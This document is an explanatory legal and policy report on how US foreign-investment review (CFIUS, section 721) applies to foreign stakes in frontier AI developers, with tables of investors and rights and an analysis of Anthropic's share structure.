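# CFIUS and presidential control of AI developers: what foreign-investment review allows

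## What foreign-investment review is, and why it is raised about AI developers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. If it finds a risk, it can impose conditions on the deal. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the President, who may block it or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell. These powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950.

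Several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have foreign funds among their shareholders. Section 721 may apply to those stakes. Keeping an investor out of such a company is an ordinary use of the law. This report is about whether the law also allows a more unusual use, in which the government relies on the investor's presence to tell the company how to build and release its models.

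### The committee and the President

CFIUS has nine full members, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. They are the Departments of the Treasury (which chairs), State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the US Trade Representative. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals involving farming. The Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Labor take part ex officio, and five more White House offices observe.

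The committee reviews transactions. It has no general charge to supervise companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) lists three kinds of deal within its reach:

- mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of an American business;
- certain foreign purchases and leases of American real estate;
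- certain smaller stakes, short of control, in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Lawyers call such a company a "TID US business", for technology, infrastructure and data.

A deal that fits one of these descriptions is a "covered transaction". All three require a foreign party, so the committee has nothing to review if a developer has only American owners and funding.

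CFIUS investigates deals, clears those that raise no unresolved concern, and can negotiate or impose conditions on the others, but only the President can prohibit a deal. The President has 15 days to decide, counted from the end of the committee's investigation or from a referral, and must announce the decision publicly. To prohibit a deal, the President must first find that credible evidence shows it threatens national security, and that no other law deals with the threat adequately, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows the President to restrict foreign dealings in a declared emergency.

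Presidents seldom issue formal orders. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from about 2024, counted six blocked transactions since 2012, three of which targeted companies that make semiconductors or chipmaking equipment. Parties who expect a referral to the President can withdraw and abandon the deal, and the law generally requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. Much of the committee's influence therefore comes from what companies agree to or give up out of public view, before a President is involved.

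### How the power grew

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. Elly Rostoum, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, traces the order to the aftermath of the 1973 oil embargo, when US officials feared what the oil-exporting states might buy with their new wealth. The order told the committee to watch foreign investment and look into worrying purchases, but it created no power to stop them.

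Congress supplied that power in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. The Exon-Florio amendment added section 721 to the Defense Production Act, allowing the President to investigate and block takeovers that could put an American business under foreign control. The President soon delegated the investigations to CFIUS but kept the power to block takeovers.

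The next big change followed a political dispute in 2006, when CFIUS cleared a purchase that would have let Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, run terminals at several American ports. Congress objected loudly, and the company gave up the terminals. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 then established the committee in statute, where before it had rested on executive orders. The act added critical infrastructure to the matters the committee weighs and required fuller reports to Congress. It also gave a statutory basis to CFIUS's existing practice of negotiating security terms with the parties to a deal and holding them to those terms. Any argument that the government can use foreign-investment law to shape how a company operates relies heavily on that part of the statute.

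AI became a concern in foreign-investment review with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). Until then, CFIUS could review an investment in a business only if it might give a foreign investor at least partial control. A Pentagon report had warned that Chinese investors were avoiding review by taking minority stakes in American startups working on "critical future technologies", including AI. Congress responded by extending review to smaller stakes in TID US businesses. In 2022 President Biden issued an order on the risks that CFIUS should consider. LawAI reads the order as identifying AI as a critical technology under FIRRMA. That reading goes a little too far, because the order guides how CFIUS assesses risk, while the legal definition of critical technology depends largely on export-control lists.

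### Why it comes up for AI now

Foreign-investment review is raised about AI developers partly because the United States has no comprehensive federal licensing law for frontier AI, so people search existing statutes for something that might serve. LawAI examined eleven groups of legal authorities to see whether each could help the government track or license advanced models. Its short answer for the whole collection was "no". It placed CFIUS among the less promising candidates and thought it unlikely to license models directly, but observed that the committee does in effect license foreign investment in companies that build AI or AI hardware. This gives the committee power over a developer's sources of money but does not by itself determine what the developer does with that money.

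The other part is the amount of foreign capital now on offer. Rostoum puts investment commitments to the United States since 2025 at $10.5 trillion, with foreign government investors behind 51% of the total and the United Arab Emirates alone promising $1.4 trillion. These figures count pledges rather than shareholdings and cover chip plants, energy and cloud computing as well as AI, and Rostoum grants that some of the money may never arrive. Her more serious point is that private firms now supply AI that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, and that sovereign wealth funds own stakes in those firms.

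Her main example, however, is a dispute over a company's own policies. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to lift certain limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon acted under other law, CFIUS played no part, and the dispute would have gone the same way if Americans had owned every share. Section 721 addresses the danger that a foreign owner will misuse an American company. A government that simply dislikes an American company's decisions has a different complaint, and the foreign shareholder may merely give it a convenient way to intervene.

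### Section 721 and the rest of the Defense Production Act

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Four of its seven titles have since lapsed, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. News that a President has "invoked" the act seldom concerns foreign investment.

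Title I allows the President to make businesses accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III pays for production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries in October. Title VII is a collection of general provisions, including section 721, which has little in common with the others. The Congressional Research Service treats CFIUS as separate from the rest of the act.

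The best-known use of the act on AI was President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies developing powerful models to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. The order appears to have relied on section 705, a power to collect information about industry, and did not involve section 721. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that the order overstepped the statute, whose purpose is to ensure that goods needed for defense are available. LawAI found the public arguments against the order's legality weak, but conceded that such an open-ended reporting duty was unusual in peacetime. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled whether it was lawful.

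Title I might go further. A LawAI memo describes a scheme in which the government allocates scarce chips only to developers that meet its requirements, or orders the rest to put other work ahead of dangerous models. In theory, that comes closer to running an AI company than anything in section 721, and it would apply whether or not the developer had a foreign shareholder. But LawAI judges that it would be an unprecedentedly aggressive reading of Title I. No President has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would restrict Title I's priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

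Titles I and III of the act expire unless Congress renews them, but section 721, the CFIUS statute, is permanent because the act's sunset clause, section 717, exempts it. Congress let the whole act lapse in 1990 and made section 721 permanent when it revived the act the next year. Most of the act, including Titles I and III, expired again on September 30, 2025, while section 721 stayed in force, as the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts noted at the time.

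Congress later renewed the expiring parts until September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text of a stopgap spending bill, then moved the date to December 11, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the House cleared the bill, with a division of such extensions in it, on September 1. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the President signed it the next day. In early December, Titles I and III therefore had only days left. The separate House bill would extend them to 2031. The committee approved it 41-0 in April, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

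General government funding also runs out on December 11. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another short extension was the most likely outcome. If Congress fails to pass one, section 721 remains law but its deadlines stop running. Funding lapses in 2025 paused deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total, and the committee was slower to accept new cases.

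### Why a grant from Congress matters

In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steel strike, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a President can give such an order only if an act of Congress or the Constitution grants the power, and that neither did. In a concurrence that later courts have treated as the standard guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's authority is greatest when Congress has granted the power and lowest when the President acts against Congress's will. The Defense Production Act then had a title on requisitioning property, but the government admitted that it had not met its conditions, and Congress let the title lapse in 1953. A President who blocks a foreign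 stake under section 721 uses a power that Congress granted, but one who cited it to take over the management of an AI company would have to find words in the statute that allow this, and without them would be in roughly the same legal position as Truman.

### Blocking, conditioning and directing

Three powers are easy to run together in this debate.

*Blocking* means keeping a foreign investor out or forcing it to sell. Section 721 plainly allows this if the transaction is covered and the President makes the two required findings. The order mainly restricts the investor. The developer may lose money it was counting on, but it still decides what to build.

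*Conditioning* means allowing the investment on terms. These terms can also bind the developer, since CFIUS may impose "any agreement or condition with any party to the covered transaction", and the developer will often be a party.

*Directing* means making the company's decisions for it. For a frontier developer, that would include orders such as these:

- train a model for a particular military task, or stop a training run;
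- serve a certain government agency, or cut off a certain customer;
- release a model by a given date, or hold it back;
- hand the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and with which anyone who has enough computing power can run it) to a custodian whom the government picks.

Section 721 does not expressly grant a power of this last kind. If the power exists, it must come from CFIUS's authority to set conditions. The case for it starts from the word "any", which appears twice in the phrase just quoted, and from the bargaining position of a company that badly needs the investment. But the words that follow allow CFIUS to set conditions only "in order to mitigate" a national security risk from the deal. The committee likewise describes its review as "solely" about the effects of the transaction.

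One way to test a proposed term is to ask whether it would make equal sense if all the shareholders were American. A rule that keeps the investor's engineers away from the model's weights would not, so it is an ordinary condition. An order to delay a release because the model could help someone build a weapon would make just as much sense, which suggests that the foreign stake is a pretext. Many terms fall between these two, such as a requirement to keep the weights in data centers that a government-approved monitor can inspect. This guards against a foreign owner but also gives the government a say over the company's most valuable asset. The parties may also agree to terms the government could not have imposed, as they did with the "golden share" in US Steel, a special share that lets the government veto some of the company's decisions.

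Blocking an investment also limits the government's power to direct the developer, because CFIUS's authority over the developer comes from the foreign stake. A President who forces the investor out gives up the legal basis for new conditions on the company. A government that wants a say in how a developer works may therefore gain more influence by threatening a block than by imposing one. How much influence the threat gives it depends on how badly the developer needs that investor's money.

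## Deciding whether a stake in an AI developer can be reviewed

CFIUS can review a foreign stake in an AI developer if the investor could control the company, or if the company is a TID US business and the stake gives the investor certain access or rights. The size of the stake alone doesn't determine whether either condition is met, so CFIUS may be able to review a fund's purchase of 0.5% of a developer but not a purchase of 8%.

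The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4565(a), outlines the test, and GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reproduces the text. CFIUS's regulations, 31 C.F.R. part 800, supply most of the detail, and CustomsMobile's *Title 31* collects their definitions.

CFIUS review first requires a "transaction" involving a "US business". Any developer engaged in interstate commerce in the United States is a US business, whoever owns it. In a transaction, someone usually acquires an ownership interest, in either new or existing shares. The company whose shares change hands is a party to the deal, along with the buyer and the seller, so a developer can become a party to a CFIUS case because an early shareholder sold to a foreign fund.

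CFIUS generally cannot review ordinary commerce. The examples in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* include a foreign company that buys a factory's whole annual output, one that licenses an American firm's technology, and one that buys a firm's proprietary software without its staff or customer lists. None of these companies has acquired a US business. By the same reasoning, CFIUS could not review a foreign company's purchase of a copy of a model's weights, although export controls might stop the sale.

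### Is the investor a foreign person?

An individual is foreign unless he or she is a US national, which means a citizen or someone who otherwise owes permanent allegiance to the United States. A naturalized founder is therefore not foreign, even with a second passport, but a founder who has only a green card is still foreign. If that founder controls the developer, the developer is a foreign person as well as a US business, and CFIUS may be able to review its purchases of other American companies. Founding a company is not itself a covered transaction, because the founder has not acquired an existing business.

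A company is a foreign entity if it was formed under foreign law and either has its principal place of business outside the United States or has its shares traded mainly on foreign exchanges. It is exempt if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. Any entity that a foreign person controls is also a foreign person, wherever it was formed, so a foreign investor cannot avoid the law by using an American subsidiary. For example, a Delaware company that a foreign sovereign wealth fund sets up to hold its shares is a foreign person.

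Investment funds are harder to assess because, in a typical venture fund, limited partners provide nearly all the capital but a general partner makes the decisions. Under the regulations, a fund's status depends mainly on its general partner. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run from California normally has its principal place of business in the United States, so it is not a foreign entity unless its shares trade mainly abroad. In one of the regulations' examples, two limited partners each hold 49% of a fund and the general partner holds 2%. The general partner has sole authority over the fund's decisions, so it alone controls the fund. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three partners control it. A fund is a foreign person if a foreign limited partner has such powers.

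A foreign limited partner may also sit on a fund's advisory board without making the fund's investments reviewable. The conditions are in eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, part of the government's online edition of the regulations:

- an American general partner must manage the fund exclusively;
- the advisory board must have no power over what the fund buys or what it does with its holdings;
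- the foreign partner must not be able to control the fund in other ways, such as by dismissing the general partner on its own;
- the foreign partner must get no nonpublic technical information from the companies in the fund, and none of the other rights that make a small stake reviewable.

If a foreign partner does get such information, CFIUS can review the stake that partner holds through the fund. In an example from eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, a fund with a qualifying manager buys 10% of a company that makes critical technology, and one foreign limited partner receives the company's technical information. That partner's indirect stake is reviewable in its own right.

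### Does the investor gain control?

The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses it, and lists ten kinds of important matter. Those central to how an AI developer works include major spending and the operating budget, new lines of business, significant contracts, research facilities, the handling of confidential technical information, and the hiring and firing of senior managers or of staff with access to sensitive technology. If a company spends much of its money on computing power, an investor with the right to approve its budget comes close to having a veto over what it trains.

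The power can come from shares, board seats, a contract, a special share or an informal understanding. No percentage settles the matter, because a small shareholder with a strong veto may have more power than a large one that has promised to stay out of the company's affairs. The regulations' own examples make this clear:

| Voting stake | Rights that come with it | Does the investor gain control? |
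|---|---|---|
| 7% | May terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | May veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Appoints one of seven directors and has standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Has two standard minority protections and has irrevocably agreed to stay passive | No |
| 50% | Has agreed not to use its votes or other rights for ten years | It could, so CFIUS can review the deal |

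The standard protections that minority shareholders commonly ask for do not in themselves amount to control. They include vetoes over a sale of substantially all the company's assets, over its contracts with majority investors and over changes to the minority investor's own class of shares, and a right to buy more shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS judges any other protection case by case. A veto on changes to a developer's safety policy would be one such case, and whether it amounts to control is arguable, since it could affect contracts, research and product releases.

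Several small investors can also control a company together. If an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each, the foreign investors control it if they have agreed to vote as a bloc, but not if each acts alone. CFIUS also considers whether the investors are arms of the same foreign state, so two sovereign wealth funds that answer to one government may count together even if each has only modest rights.

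A deal that could give a foreign person control is a "covered control transaction". CFIUS can review it regardless of what the company makes or which country the investor comes from.

### If not, is it a covered investment?

A stake short of control is reviewable if the company is a TID US business and the investment gives the foreign person any one of three things:

1. access to "material nonpublic technical information" that the company holds;
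2. a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings or a right to nominate a director;
3. involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

There is no minimum stake for review. In one example, an investor buys 4% of a company that makes a critical technology and may send an observer to board meetings, which is enough to make the investment reviewable. In another, the investor has no observer, but the investment is still reviewable because the company must consult the investor about licensing the technology to others.

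Involvement includes advising a decision-maker or giving input into a final decision, and the right to do so counts even if the investor never uses it. Substantive decisions include research budgets, corporate strategy, strategic partnerships, security protocols and who may access the technology. An agreement that lets an investor comment on a developer's plans for a critical technology could therefore make even a very small stake reviewable.

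Financial information about the company's performance does not count as technical information. An investor may also learn that the company has completed a prototype, as long as the notice contains no technical details. By the same reasoning, monthly revenue figures and news that a training run has finished would probably not count as technical information, but an explanation of how the run worked might.

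### When is a frontier developer a TID US business?

*Critical technology.* A company qualifies if it designs, develops, tests or makes a critical technology. The term includes military items on the US Munitions List, many items on the Commerce Control List of goods and software with both civilian and military uses, certain nuclear items and biological agents, and "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under a 2018 export law. Being advanced does not by itself make an AI system a critical technology.

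The legal status of model weights is unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. In May 2025 it announced that it would drop the rule, but such an announcement does not by itself remove an entry from the Commerce Control List, so the parties to a deal have to check the list.

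Commerce has since restricted models more directly. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. The law firm called this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. It also described Commerce's growing use of letters that impose license requirements on a single company. Such a letter probably does not make a model a critical technology, because the CFIUS definition refers to items on the control lists, and a letter to one exporter does not add items to those lists.

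However, a developer may qualify through its other work. Advanced AI chips and some encryption software are on the Commerce Control List, so a developer that designs either could be a TID US business even if its models are not controlled. Work on weapons systems might also qualify. Using someone else's critical technology is not enough. In one example, a manufacturer does not become a TID US business by buying a controlled component, checking that it fits and building it into a product. A developer that fills a data center with another company's chips is in much the same position.

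*Personal data* is the surest ground for reviewing a stake in a developer with a popular chatbot. A company generally qualifies if, at any point in the previous 12 months, it has held or collected identifiable data on more than one million people in any of ten sensitive categories, and some of those people are US citizens. The categories include health, location, biometric data and signs of financial distress. The threshold applies to the total across categories, so financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 are enough.

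Conversations with a chatbot do not clearly fit the category for private messages, which covers communications between users on a service whose main purposes include carrying them. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so a company that stores those conversations under named accounts probably holds health and financial data on far more than a million people. Data does not count if it is anonymized and no one involved in the deal can undo the anonymization, or if it is encrypted and the company cannot decrypt it.

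The million-person minimum does not apply if the company tailors its products to a federal agency with defense, intelligence or homeland security duties, or markets them to the agency's staff. A developer that builds a special version of its model for the Pentagon would meet this test, but it would still need to hold data in one of the ten categories.

Owning a data center seldom makes a developer a TID US business. For stakes short of control, CFIUS uses a closed list of critical infrastructure, and the only data centers on it, in Proskauer's *Appendix A to part 800*, are those where undersea cables come ashore. An ordinary training site in Texas is not on the list, however large. Its power supply may be, because the list includes generating plants that are part of the bulk electricity system and batteries that are part of that system or connect to it.

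The same list includes certain "industrial resources", other than off-the-shelf goods, that a company has made under a top-priority defense order in the past 24 months or with money from Title III of the Defense Production Act in the past 60 months. It is doubtful that an AI system counts as an industrial resource, but if it does, a stake in a developer that took such an order or such money would be easier to review under section 721.

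Which of these grounds a developer falls under affects whether access to its technical information makes a stake reviewable. The regulations define "material nonpublic technical information" as information needed to make a critical technology, or information about the design, location or operation of listed infrastructure. If a developer qualifies only through its users' data, an investor could therefore learn how the company trains its models without that access making the stake reviewable. A board seat or a say over the data would still make it reviewable. The risk that a foreign investor will learn how to build a frontier model is perhaps the most obvious reason to review a small stake, and it depends more than any other reason on whether the export lists cover AI.

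If Commerce added weights to those lists by controlling them as an emerging technology, that change alone would not make an investment reviewable if the parties had already agreed to it in a binding contract. Investments agreed to later would not be exempt.

### Exceptions

A foreign person may hold up to 10% of a company's voting shares without review if the holding is "solely for the purpose of passive investment". The investor must have no power to control the company, no plan to seek that power, and none of the three kinds of access or rights that make a smaller stake reviewable. For example, a fund that buys 5% and may appoint one of eleven directors is not passive. The price paid for the shares doesn't matter.

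The 10% figure is a limit on this exception, though people sometimes mistake it for the threshold for CFIUS jurisdiction. A 12% stake with no special rights falls outside the exception, but CFIUS can review it only if the holder could control the developer. If the developer is a TID US business, CFIUS can review even a 2% stake that comes with a board seat.

CFIUS gives better treatment to some investors from four close allies, which it calls excepted states: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An "excepted investor" from one of them can take a board seat in a TID US business without review, but CFIUS can still review a deal that gives it control. A company qualifies only if at least 75% of its directors are nationals of the United States or an excepted state, with no other nationality that would disqualify them. Any foreign shareholder with 10% or more must also come from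 an excepted state or be a company formed and based in one or in the United States. A London investment company with a 10% shareholder from the Gulf would therefore usually not qualify.

Treasury is also designing a Known Investor Program to speed up reviews for investors it has already vetted. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) warned against describing the program as a change to CFIUS's jurisdiction, since the program's terms were still under development.

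A loan alone is not covered, but it can be if it gives the lender rights typical of a shareholder. In one example, a foreign bank lends to a TID US business in return for dividends and one of fifteen board seats, and CFIUS can review the loan. For convertible notes, which turn into shares later, CFIUS considers how soon conversion is likely, whether the investor can bring it about, and whether the resulting rights can already be determined. If the investor can convert at will after six months and would then own half the company, CFIUS may take those future rights into account from the start.

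A deal intended to evade section 721 is also a covered transaction. For example, if a foreign investor tries to avoid the law by giving an American friend money to buy shares on its behalf, the purchase is covered even though the buyer on paper is a US citizen.

### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. Parties file because they want the protection of clearance or expect CFIUS to find the deal anyway. They must file in two cases, both of which apply only if the company is a TID US business and the deal is already a covered transaction.

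The first concerns large stakes with state backing. The parties must file if a foreign person in which a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes acquires at least 25% of the company's votes, though excepted states are exempt. For indirect holdings, eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* treats a parent, which includes an owner of half or more, as owning all of its subsidiary. Suppose a government owns 75% of company B, and B owns 51% of the investor. B counts as owning 100% of the investor, so the government's share is 75%, and the parties must file if the investor is buying 25% or more. If B owns 49% instead, the government's share is 0.75 × 49%, or 36.75%, and this duty does not apply.

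If a general partner runs a fund, the 49% test applies only to the state's interest in the general partner, so a government could supply nearly all of the fund's money as a limited partner without meeting the test. A 25% stake in a frontier developer would also cost an enormous sum, so a sovereign fund can invest a large amount and still be well below the level at which it must file.

The other filing duty concerns critical technology and has no minimum stake. The parties must file if the company would need a US license to export its technology to the investor, or to someone who holds 25% or more of the investor's votes. Most exceptions to the license requirement do not remove this duty, although one that covers many encryption products does. If Commerce required a license to export model weights to an investor's home country, a 1% stake with a board observer would normally need a filing.

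In both cases the deadline is 30 days before the deal closes. The parties may submit either a full notice or a shorter form called a declaration.

### How long a stake remains open to review

CFIUS can review a deal that the parties never submitted, called a "non-notified transaction", even after it closes. It can ask the parties for information and then request a filing. If they do not file, a member agency can start a review itself with an "agency notice".

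Under the rule as of January 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, a member agency generally has three years from the completion of a deal to file a notice. After that, the committee's chair, the Treasury Secretary, can still file one after consulting the other members, and the rule sets no final date for doing so. CFIUS called in the purchase of Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment, for review after four years. The President's power to order a sale applies to control transactions since August 1988 and to most covered investments since February 2020.

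A deal gets "safe harbor" once CFIUS tells the parties in writing that it has concluded all action. After that, with limited exceptions, neither the committee nor the President may use their section 721 powers against it. A deal also gets safe harbor if the President announces a decision not to act, or if CFIUS advises after a filing that the transaction is not covered. When parties submit a short declaration, CFIUS sometimes replies that it cannot complete action on the basis of the declaration. They may then close the deal, but it has no safe harbor.

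FindLaw's *Finality of actions under section 721* ties the main exceptions to the rule on agency notices. CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal in these circumstances:

- A party gave the committee false or misleading material information, or left material information out.
- A party, or the company that resulted from the deal, materially breached a mitigation agreement or condition. The agency that monitors the agreement must certify the breach, and CFIUS must find that no other adequate remedy exists. For cases that began before August 13, 2018, the breach must also have been intentional.
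- CFIUS treated a deal as outside its jurisdiction because the buyer was an excepted investor, and the buyer ceased to meet certain of the conditions within three years of closing. Here an agency normally has one year from closing to file a notice and can never file after three.

CFIUS says it can also reopen a case over a material misstatement to the agencies that monitor compliance. It cannot reopen one because a new administration sees the risk differently or because the developer's models have become far more capable since the review. A President who wanted to use an old foreign stake to gain influence over a developer would therefore face far fewer limits if nobody had ever filed it with CFIUS. If CFIUS had cleared the stake, the government would have to find a false statement or a breach, or wait for a new transaction.

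Developers raise money often, so new transactions are common. If CFIUS has cleared an investor's 4% stake with a board observer, the investor can buy another 5% without a further review as long as it gains no new rights. If the second purchase brings a right to appoint a director, CFIUS can review it. An investor that CFIUS has cleared to take direct control can buy more of the company without another review. In one example, an investor buys 40% with important rights, gets clearance, and acquires the other 60% three years later. A change in rights can also be a transaction by itself. If an investor has held 10% of a TID US business for years with no special rights, CFIUS can review the investment as soon as the business gives the investor a board seat, even if the investor buys no more shares.

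### One investor, five sets of rights

Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion. It is a TID US business because it holds health data on millions of Americans through its chatbot, but it has no critical technology. A fund wholly owned by a foreign government outside the four excepted states wants to invest in it directly.

| Voting stake | Price | What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
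|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $24 billion | Votes and financial reports; the fund has a purely passive purpose | No | No |
| 6% | $24 billion | The same, plus briefings on how the company trains its models | Probably not, while the models are not a critical technology | No |
| 0.5% | $2 billion | A board observer | Yes, as a covered investment | No |
| 6% | $24 billion | Vetoes over important matters, including dismissal of the chief executive | Yes, as a control transaction | No |
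| 25% | $100 billion | One board seat and no power to decide important matters | Yes, as a covered investment | Yes |

If the models became a critical technology before the fund signed, the briefings listed in the second row would make that $24 billion stake reviewable. The parties would also have to file if exporting the technology to the fund required a license.

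## Which frontier developers have foreign investors, and with what rights

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, have taken money from foreign governments' funds. The parties often announce the sums but rarely the rights that came with the money, which usually determine whether CFIUS can review a stake. The table lists the main foreign holdings on the public record as of early December 2026.

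| Developer | Foreign investor | Known stake | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 11% in December 2025, with about 13% expected after a February 2026 deal | Undisclosed; a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Undisclosed; invested in October 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Undisclosed; part of a September 2025 round that sold about 7% of the company | Undisclosed |
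| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) and MGX | Undisclosed; both had leading roles in a February 2026 round that sold about 8% | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | A company tied to Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | About 3% in March 2024 | Shares without votes |
| xAI, in SpaceX | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | About a quarter of 1% of SpaceX in February 2026 | No special rights disclosed |
| xAI, in SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | Undisclosed; all had invested in xAI by December 2024 | No special rights disclosed |
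| Google, Meta, Microsoft | Norway's sovereign wealth fund, among many others | A little over 1% of each | Ordinary votes |

None of these investors or developers appears to have announced a CFIUS review of the investments. The law keeps filings confidential, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no review took place.

MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It is not public whether MGX receives technical briefings from any of these companies. If it received them from all three, it could compare the rivals' methods.

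### OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has the largest known foreign stake in a frontier developer. It reported owning about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which it expected would raise its stake to about 13%.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all of OpenAI's directors since a restructuring in October 2025, and can remove them, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. A shareholder as large as SoftBank would normally expect some say in choosing directors. SoftBank may still have a contractual right to observe meetings or comment on plans, but the companies have not published their agreement.

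SoftBank also had some influence over the restructuring. When it announced an investment of up to $40 billion in April 2025, it said the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. CFIUS's regulations treat the power to decide important matters, including reorganization, as control, and an investor who can withhold $20 billion arguably comes close to deciding whether a company reorganizes. But the condition looks more like hard bargaining than control, because OpenAI was free to refuse and raise the money elsewhere, and the condition had no further effect once OpenAI met it.

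### Anthropic

Anthropic first took money from a Gulf sovereign wealth fund in a 2025 funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that the company had named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in the round, which raised $13 billion and valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Investors in the round therefore bought about 7.1% of the company in total. The Qatari fund was one of many, alongside GIC and a Canadian pension fund, so its purchase was well below 10%.

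AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that GIC and the American fund Coatue led the next round, in February 2026. Anthropic named MGX as one of several co-leads. The round raised $30 billion, or about 7.9% of the company at its $380 billion valuation. According to Augment Pulse, the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix have also invested.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused the company of a double standard for warning about authoritarian governments while Abu Dhabi owned part of it. CFIUS would consider what Abu Dhabi can do or learn as a shareholder. The best public clue is a memo, reported by Wired in July 2025, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company should seek Gulf money but keep it to narrow, purely financial investments. If the later agreements followed that plan, they gave the funds no board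 observer and no technical briefings, and CFIUS would have little to review. But the memo came before the deals and does not show what the investors negotiated.

Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the filing's China-related risks as geopolitical competition, limits on market access, data restrictions, export controls and cyber threats. These risks concern Anthropic's customers and technology more than its shareholders.

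### Why Anthropic's shareholders will have so little say

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally no votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
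| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their task is to help the company balance profit against its public mission. Because the trust chooses most of the directors, public shareholders cannot take over the board.

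Class A shareholders cannot outvote the founders on other matters either, because the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. A foreign fund that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5% of the votes, which it could use only on general matters and to elect the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose.

The largest outside shareholders are American and have even less voting power. Amazon is projected to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the offering, both in Class N shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). These shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a foreign fund that bought Amazon's stake would gain votes that Amazon never had. If Amazon and Google held all the Class N stock, the fund would have roughly 8.5% of the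 general vote. With the company worth nearly a trillion dollars, the stake would cost well over $100 billion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Fortune reported in October that the founders lose their special vote when fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then have more influence in ordinary votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

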